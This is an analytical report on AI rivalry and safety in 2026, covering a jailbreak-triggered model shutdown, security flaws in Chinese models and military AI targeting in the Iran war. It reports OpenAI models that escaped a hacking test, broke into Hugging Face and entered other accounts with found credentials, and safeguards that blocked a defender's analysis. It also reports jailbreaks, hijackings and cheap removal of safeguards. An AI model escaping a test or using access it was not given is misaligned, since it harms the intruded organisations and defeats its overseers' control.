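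Losing foreign customers' trust could matter more. Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order mainly took the models away from people in friendly countries. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that foreign customers might gradually move to models built in their own countries and that American companies might hesitate to release new ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong reason to build their own frontier models or find a less restrictive supplier. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines what the American controls mean for countries that want AI they can rely on without another government's permission. At the G7 summit in June, American allies called for global cooperation on safety standards. None of this shows that a government replaced an American model with a Chinese one because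 of the shutdown.

The closest thing to an official Chinese comment is Xi Jinping's July 17 speech in Shanghai, which warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House read this as a clear criticism of the United States, but Xi could have been thinking of chip controls as much as Anthropic. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" as Americans cut each other off.

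If Kimi K2.7 could already do the same work, the flaw gave those hackers almost nothing new. Anthropic knew of no harm caused by the jailbreak. Nearly all the known harm came from the order. Customers lost access for more than two weeks, the company's foreign employees lost a tool for their research, and allies learned that Washington could switch off a model they were using. The order may have made Anthropic repair the flaw faster, but the company could have installed the new classifier without a worldwide shutdown. The order is unlikely to have changed who was ahead in capability, because two or three weeks is short compared with China's lag of roughly four to nine months.

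### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, much of it over a weekend. The agent had reached some internal datasets and several sets of login details. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered public models or datasets, but was still checking whether it had reached any customer data. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible.

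On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had broken into Hugging Face. The models had escaped from a test of hacking ability and worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to find out how much the models could do. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

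A week later, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used login details they found online to enter one account on each of four other services. It had found a few similar cases in other tests, but nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. The company shut down the prototype, which it had never planned to release. It also tightened controls on its research systems and reported the software flaws its models had found.

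Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, and called for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also demanded answers. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on July 23 because the company was still investigating. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and the safety organization Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior and publish their findings.

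Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI publicly admitted any involvement, which makes it hard to believe the critics who accused OpenAI of exaggerating. A better criticism is that OpenAI tested dangerous abilities without enough protection. Its own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. If so, the same safeguards could have raised an alarm during the test, even if OpenAI didn't want them to block the models.

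### A Chinese model helps with the investigation

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, running on its own computers, to investigate an attack that turned out to have come from American models. Running the model locally also kept the stolen login details inside the company. With AI, the analysis took hours, when it would normally take days.

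The case gave a Chinese model good publicity and showed an advantage of open weights. GLM-5.2 is useful to criminals because it will do dangerous work, but the case showed that this can also help their victims. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That model doesn't have to be Chinese, and companies can also make exceptions to their safeguards for defenders they trust. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work.

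OpenAI's customers don't seem to have left. According to a report that Willison quotes, its annualized revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to more than $40 billion, because of the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but customers had little reason to leave because it hadn't harmed them. The attack probably affected the race more by leading OpenAI to slow parts of its research in August than by driving customers away.

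The US government had shut down Fable 5 over a jailbreak with no known victims, but as far as is publicly known, it issued no similar order after OpenAI's models broke into a real company. This may be because releasing the models was not the problem. OpenAI controlled them and had already shut down the prototype. Still, the contrast makes it harder to argue that the government responds to failures according to how much harm they cause.

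### Government approval before release

The government had already begun to review new models before their release. In May, Trump canceled the signing of a draft executive order because of concerns that it could slow American companies racing against China, according to Just Security. This is good evidence that the rivalry briefly delayed a safety measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order he signed on June 2 set up the voluntary 30-day review and told agencies to build a classified test of hacking abilities to decide which models the review should cover.

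Ten days later, the government forced Fable 5 off the market. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration.

OpenAI's next release followed this pattern. On June 26, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" for customers. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the policy analyst Adam Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, describes these events.

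By mid-July, the government was also choosing which organizations could use the most powerful models early, two people told CNBC. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. The White House said participation was voluntary (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). An official denied that the government approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

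In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Conner argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The paper comes from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but its argument holds up well. A company that delays its product until officials approve it is in much the same position as one that needs a license, and may be worse off because it has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

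The review system also has a gap, which the Hugging Face incident exposed. Officials review models that companies plan to release, but the break-in happened inside OpenAI's research systems, and one of the models responsible was a prototype that would never have come up for review. Chatham House made a similar point about the timing. A government worried about models escaping control would need to monitor how companies test models, as well as which ones they release.

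Z.ai and Moonshot don't need Washington's approval to publish their models, so the delays affect only American companies. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies win, especially in foreign markets. The delays in June and July lasted only two or three weeks, far too short to erase the American lead. A six-month review would be much more dangerous, because a Chinese company might release an equally capable model before the review ended.

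## Do buyers abandon models with known security flaws?

Most customers stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI after the failures of summer 2026, but those failures did customers little direct harm. DeepSeek's security flaws put customers at more direct risk. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were very easy to hijack and jailbreak, and hijacking harms the people who use a model. DeepSeek's business still grew quickly over the following year, which suggests that buyers did not care much about security.

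### Downloads

In the same release, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That rise came before the findings, so it isn't evidence that buyers read them and didn't care. CAISI also found that one of the American models it tested did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, which gave buyers a reason besides security to leave.

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models in the year before the House committees' report of November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This later figure covers Chinese models as a group, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's share rose or fell after the findings.

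Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while other people download models they never use. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. Yet by September 2026, newer Kimi models were earning far more from American companies than DeepSeek was.

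### Usage and spending

Usage on the marketplace OpenRouter is more revealing, because developers there can switch models easily. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) there. From February 8, 2026, the share was at least 30% every week, according to CNBC figures that Park reported for the news site Forkast. By mid-July it had reached a record 58% (Fortune, 2026). So most of the growth came after CAISI's findings.

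Token counts, however, overstate the number of satisfied customers. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so it uses far more text than a person does. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that an agent's request averages about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. A few companies that run many agents on a cheap model can therefore shift the figures for the whole platform.

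Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. DeepSeek accounted for 46% of open-weight tokens and 31% of the money spent on them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. This implies that DeepSeek received very roughly 8% of all spending on the platform.

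DeepSeek's share among large companies is probably much smaller. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. Of what their companies spent on open models, 89% went to Chinese models, including 61% to Kimi and 15% to DeepSeek, according to the Chinese outlet 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). But open models received only 4% of the companies' total spending on models, according to 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), so DeepSeek received about 0.6% of the total.

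Spending figures have the opposite fault from token counts, since they miss companies that download a model and run it themselves. Ramp's index, for example, counts a business as using AI only if it pays for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). OpenRouter's data also miss companies that run models themselves, along with everyone who buys directly from a developer or through a cloud provider.

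Even so, DeepSeek's revenue has grown fast. It took in about $70.7 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to a report cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). *More US firms turn to China’s DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reported that DeepSeek topped Ramp's list of trending suppliers to American companies in June. That list tracks companies' first purchases from a supplier, according to *美企苦高价AI久矣？* (东方财富网, 2026), so the ranking reflects new customers rather than existing ones who stayed.

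DeepSeek might have grown even faster without the security findings, which may have kept some cautious buyers from considering it. CAISI also tested older models, R1 and V3.1, while the most popular DeepSeek model in late 2026 was V4.1 Flash, which resisted hijacking completely in Reflection AI's tests. Some of DeepSeek's recent customers may therefore have bought a model that no longer had the flaw most likely to hurt them.

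But many buyers didn't wait for that improvement. Lindy, a San Francisco startup with 25 employees, switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026, after its monthly AI bill had grown larger than its payroll. V4 Pro's refusals were still easy to bypass, and the cheaper V4 Flash was still fairly easy to hijack. Lindy reported that the switch cut the cost of running models by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses.

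### What the House investigation found

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. Their Republican chairs reported in November that companies chose the models for a combination of price, performance and flexibility that no American developer matched. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

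The committees obtained unusually detailed accounts from three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One answers about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "very good" and "fast and cheap", according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one.

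IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Counting contracts would therefore have missed their use of Chinese AI.

Some of the use of Chinese models was also hidden from customers. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer worked it out. Programmers who knew about the security flaws in Chinese models might have used one without realizing it, so their continued use of Cursor doesn't show how much they care about security.

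DoorDash's account suggests that difficulty switching is not the main reason companies stay with Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. But it kept using Chinese models for its other uses too, even though it said it could move most of those almost immediately.

By running Qwen in the United States, Airbnb greatly reduced the risk that customers' data would reach China, as the committees acknowledged. This dealt with a danger that could have embarrassed the company, although keeping a model on American servers does not stop anyone from hijacking it. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported the view of Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money,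 which is too strong given Airbnb's precaution.

Three companies are too few to show how common such use is, and the chairs call them illustrative. But other companies have made similar choices. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers and nearly halved its spending on AI. Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen for document review that it used to do with Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey built one on Kimi K3. Lawyers and exchanges have a lot to lose from a leak, so even buyers with strong reasons to care about security do not rule out Chinese models.

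### Does a government ban change anything?

On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security made public an order banning DeepSeek from most civilian federal agencies. Agencies must remove the company's models and any technology developed with them. The order dated from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that the department was concerned about data protection and malware. Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) described the fear that government employees using DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China. But the department did not specify the threats behind its decision, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). The ban is therefore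 weak evidence that the government was reacting to CAISI's findings, especially as it came about ten months after those findings.

The ban had no visible effect on DeepSeek's popularity elsewhere. In the week of October 5, before the order became public, V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion tokens on OpenRouter (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). In the week ending November 22, a newer version handled 65 trillion and the older one 15.4 trillion (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*). The two ranked first and second on the platform.

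That is a weak test, because the ban doesn't apply to private companies and federal agencies are unlikely to buy AI through OpenRouter. DeepSeek had also just released the newer version, which would have attracted users with or without a ban. At most, the figures show that private buyers didn't treat the government's decision as a warning to stop using DeepSeek.

The order may be difficult to enforce inside the government. Agencies can easily block DeepSeek's website, but finding its models inside other companies' products is much harder, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An agency that bought a product like Composer 2 might not know which model it contained. Partly for this reason, the House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

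The chairs also compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs picked an example that supports the restrictions they want on Chinese models, but the history fits the DeepSeek figures, since buyers ignored a public warning when nobody forced or paid them to act on it.

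### When the less secure model is the better deal

A company can take a model's security flaw seriously and still be right, from its own point of view, to buy the model. Suppose a less secure model would save a firm $800,000 a year but raise its yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 12%. The 11-percentage-point increase raises the firm's expected yearly loss by 0.11 times the cost of a breach. This exceeds the saving only if a breach costs the firm more than $800,000 ÷ 0.11, or about $7.3 million.

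These numbers are invented, although the twelvefold difference is similar to CAISI's result in simulated hijackings of DeepSeek agents. A real firm's chance of a breach also depends on what its agents can access and who wants to attack it.

The firm can often reduce the extra risk with basic precautions. Reflection AI found that a short instruction prevented most hijackings by a simple hidden message. If precautions like this cut the yearly risk with the cheaper model from 12% to 3%, the more secure model would be worth its price only if a breach cost at least $40 million. Lindy saves millions of dollars a year by using DeepSeek. Even if it saved only $2 million a year and took on the full extra 11 points of risk, switching would save money on average unless a breach cost more than about $18 million. Many firms with 25 employees don't have that much to lose, and a firm has little reason to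 worry about losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

The larger problem is that the firm doesn't count other people's losses. Suppose a breach would cost the firm $5 million and its customers another $10 million. The less secure model adds $550,000 a year to the firm's expected losses but saves it $800,000, so the firm buys it and comes out $250,000 ahead. But the extra expected loss to the firm and its customers together is $1.65 million, which is $850,000 more than the saving. If the law made the firm compensate its customers in full, the firm would choose the more secure model.

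Weak refusals matter even less to the buyer. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Banks can suffer such an attack without ever using DeepSeek, and a company like Lindy loses nothing from it. A customer who only wants help with email therefore has no financial reason to pay for a model that refuses to help hackers.

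The developer may not pay for the damage either. War on the Rocks argues that nobody is currently responsible for harm that results from publishing or hosting open-weight models, and recommends that Congress begin extending software liability rules to the companies that distribute them. Such rules would be hard to write because removing a downloaded model's safeguards is cheap. According to the House report, removing them from Z.ai's newest open-weight model cost about $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

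### Could security become a selling point?

There is a reasonable case that security flaws could drive buyers away. A hospital or bank that leaks data may face fines, lawsuits and angry customers, so a breach could easily cost it more than $7.3 million. Hijackings also become more costly as companies give agents more access. Governments can also refuse to buy a model that fails a test, so developers that want their business have to pass it.

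Chinese developers, which had rarely published safety results, have begun to show more concern for safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese company to include outside evaluations of the most serious risks. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed.

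But it isn't clear that customers asked for any of it. Thorbecke credits the debates abroad and growing pressure from the Chinese government, which is planning new AI laws and in September added loss of control to its official list of AI risks. Ordinary business customers would also rarely think about a risk of that kind.

The sales figures suggest that some safety measures do little harm to sales, but they don't show that buyers reward safety. In the month after its October release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's use on OpenRouter grew at least tenfold, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. It received 10.1% of the money spent on coding, second only to Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's decision to reduce the model's hacking abilities evidently didn't ruin it as a coding tool. But use of new models often grows quickly, and nothing suggests that programmers chose this one because it was worse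 at hacking.

Spending on American models doesn't clearly show whether buyers reward security. Anthropic handles about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but receives roughly half of the money, according to Fortune. Its models have been among the hardest to hijack, and some customers may well be paying for that. But its models are also among the most capable, and a company that pays more for better code looks the same in the data as one that pays more for better security.

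Fable 5, which has unusually strong safeguards, is a more discouraging example. In July it made up only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models by businesses on Ramp. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. Price probably explains most of Fable 5's low share, since it cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its safeguards also mainly protect other people from the user, so customers could reasonably see them as a defect if their harmless work was interrupted.

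Investors don't clearly reward safety either. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and $65 billion by July 17. It had mixed results on safeguards and security, but the rise in its value doesn't prove that investors don't care about safety. The $65 billion valuation was about 600 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, so investors were betting almost entirely on future growth. Eager investors also had few alternatives, because Z.ai was the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. There is also no evidence that they were rewarding its unusually good resistance to hijacking.

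To tell whether buyers favor more secure models, researchers would need to compare models with similar prices and abilities but different security, or find buyers who changed suppliers because of a test result. None of the adoption figures provides either kind of evidence. A survey asking companies which models they had rejected, and why, would help, because buyers who never sign up don't appear in download or payment data.

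Government purchasing could reward security where the market hasn't, but only if the rules depend on how secure a model is. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and the most sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, with few exceptions. This would address their fears about Chinese influence and dependence, but it would exclude Kimi K3, which Reflection AI's hidden message never hijacked, and allow Inkling 1T, a Western model that the same message often hijacked. A Chinese developer would gain nothing by making its models more secure. A maximum hijacking rate for every supplier would give developers in both countries a reason to improve.

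## Have AI failures changed how armed forces compete?

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most buyers to want AI that works, because a failure may lead them to bomb the wrong building, waste missiles or lose a battle. Yet in January 2026 the Pentagon decided that moving slowly was a greater danger than AI failures. Seven weeks later, the United States went to war with Iran and relied heavily on AI to choose its targets.

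### How unreliable AI can weaken an army

Suppose one army's analysts prepare 100 targets a day and identify 98% of them correctly. A second army uses AI to prepare 1,000 a day, of which 95% are correct. The second army hits 950 real targets a day instead of 98, and many commanders would accept 50 mistakes a day to do that. Then the enemy works out what the AI looks for and sets up decoys, until only half the targets it picks are real. The second army now fires 500 missiles a day at false targets. If it has 4,000 missiles left, it will run out in four days and waste half of them.

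These numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy matters more as speed increases. Decoys fool human analysts too, but analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in a model affects every unit that uses it. An army that fields a system first also gives its rivals an earlier chance to study the system's weaknesses.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) apply similar reasoning to the rivalry with China in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. They argue that if the United States accepts weaker safety standards to adopt AI faster, it will give its adversaries more flaws to exploit and may lose ground. They also point out that American engineers set numerical limits on risk even during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project,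 proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on a similar limit for AI.

The comparison is imperfect, because a power station doesn't have to outpace an enemy, and an army at war may reasonably accept dangers that a civilian regulator would not. But without some limit on those dangers, an army will find it hard to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to use.

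### The Pentagon's case for speed

The opposing argument is that an army can lose by waiting for AI to become reliable. Annett, writing for the National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns against treating AI as something that needs more research before wide use. Its examples are drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when aircraft will need maintenance. These are good reasons to adopt AI quickly for office work and repairs, where people can usually catch a mistake in time, but much weaker reasons to rush a system that picks targets.

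In its AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Pentagon told senior leaders to accept that in the race for military AI, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk.

The strategy orders officials to get the latest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also tells them to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. The same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself is one of the obstacles, though the order could also mean removing whatever delays a test. A new board can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

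The 30-day rule could make careful testing difficult. OpenAI released several models in September 2026 alone. An army that wants each new model within a month will keep replacing models whose faults it has begun to learn with unfamiliar ones.

The memo is unusually direct evidence that competition can lower a government's safety standards, because it accepts a risk and gives the race as the reason. It never names China, but refers to "adversaries" and "the AI arms race". However, an order to hurry doesn't show which tests anyone skipped.

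The publication Inkstick criticized the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is mostly right, since the required measures include how quickly units deploy AI and how much they use it, but the memo also calls for evidence of "mission impact". Measured by usage, the policy is a success. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. A later Navy strategy repeated the judgment that moving slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

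### Danzig's warning

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, raised the contrary worry eight years earlier in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Superior weapons can deter an enemy from attacking, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents because nobody chooses to have them.

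Danzig also expected new technologies to spread quickly to countries with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. As more complex systems interacted, they could go wrong in more ways. The search for superiority would therefore make armed forces more likely to lose control of what they had built. Danzig doubted that requiring a person to approve what the machine proposes, known as keeping a human "in the loop", would help much, and thought it would help less over time.

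Foreign Policy (2018) made a related comparison with stock markets, where trading programs have caused prices to collapse within minutes. Nobody can halt a battle the way regulators can halt trading during such a crash.

Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate these risks. So he could not show that accidents would do more harm than delay, and the Pentagon's memo doesn't show that delay would do more harm than accidents. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems that fail less destructively and recover more easily. This advice is easier to defend than his forecast, because it would be useful even if accidents turned out to be rare.

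### Maven in the war with Iran

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. By April 8, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to a White House count.

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort through drone footage. The software company Palantir has since turned it into a system that combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how it works at a Palantir conference in March. A commander can use this one program, which replaces eight or nine others, to identify a target, find the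 unit best placed to strike it, and choose a route and weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

Anthropic's language model Claude, which was added to Maven in late 2024, summarized documents and helped users produce and rank lists of targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps other software identify points of interest and doesn't create targets directly. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief later disclosed that the Pentagon had also used xAI's Grok against Iran.

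### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American news reports often put the death toll at about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

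The Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, human rights reports and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile hit the school. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that an unnamed US official told the press in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The government has not formally accepted blame. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon still hadn't published them in late October. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from press reports, many based on anonymous officials.

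According to these reports, the building had once been part of a military base. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and noted this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. The satellite images were seven years old.

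People disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, and that AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

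Later reports gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) described a Pentagon finding that both old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

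These accounts are mostly compatible. The false information came from people and an old database, so an army without AI could have made the same mistake. But if Bloomberg is right, Maven passed the error on as a recommendation, and a person then approved it. Danzig saw this weakness in human approval. A reviewer who relies on the same wrong entry the machine used has little reason to object. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who fears that approval could become a formality because people trust the machine's recommendations.

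The speed of the bombing is not a fully convincing explanation for the strike on the school, because the school was hit on the first day and was probably a planned target that officials could have checked before the war. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip a check of the underlying intelligence before strikes on the first day of a campaign. That check is optional, and it is still unclear whether anyone ordered it. However, preparing 1,000 targets for one day means there are more to check, and the number of checkers may not have grown as fast.

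The rivalry with China may have played a small, indirect part in the American database's errors about Minab. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles and other priorities such as China and North Korea. If so, the database may be more accurate about Chinese targets than it was about Minab. But a war with China would cover far more territory, against an enemy better able to deceive.

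### What changed after the strike

The strike didn't reduce the Pentagon's reliance on Maven. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike seriously harms civilians.

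Some procedures became stricter. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more public information and updates planned targets more carefully before a strike. But the most important fault remains, because Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself.

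These repairs support both sides of the argument about speed. An army that uses a system in war finds faults it might have missed in tests, and the memo describes American combat data as an advantage no other military can match. But the engineers added the checks within seven months of the strike, so they could probably have added at least some of them before the war if someone had treated an outdated database as a danger worth testing for.

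The Pentagon had already cut the staff responsible for preventing such mistakes. A program begun in 2022 required planners to map where civilians were and analyze the risks to them before an attack. The administration ended it in 2025, as Allam (2026) reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. This is a lower safety standard, but competition with China doesn't seem to be the reason. Allam links the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

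The speed probably didn't gain the United States much either. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, wrote that strategic air power had failed "yet again", even with AI's help. Bombing campaigns often failed to force a surrender long before AI, so even a perfectly reliable Maven might have produced the same result.

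Hitting moving missile launchers before they fire would be a better test of the Pentagon's approach, because minutes matter. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) concludes that AI shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, but that analysts still need to know when to question the system's output.

### A supplier's limits on military use

Anthropic lost its military work because it would not let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, not because the model had failed. The January strategy had called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

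The dispute became public after reports that American forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon ended a $200 million contract and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Gizmodo, it had never done that to an American company before. A federal judge blocked the label in March, but Klare reported in May that the military had barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

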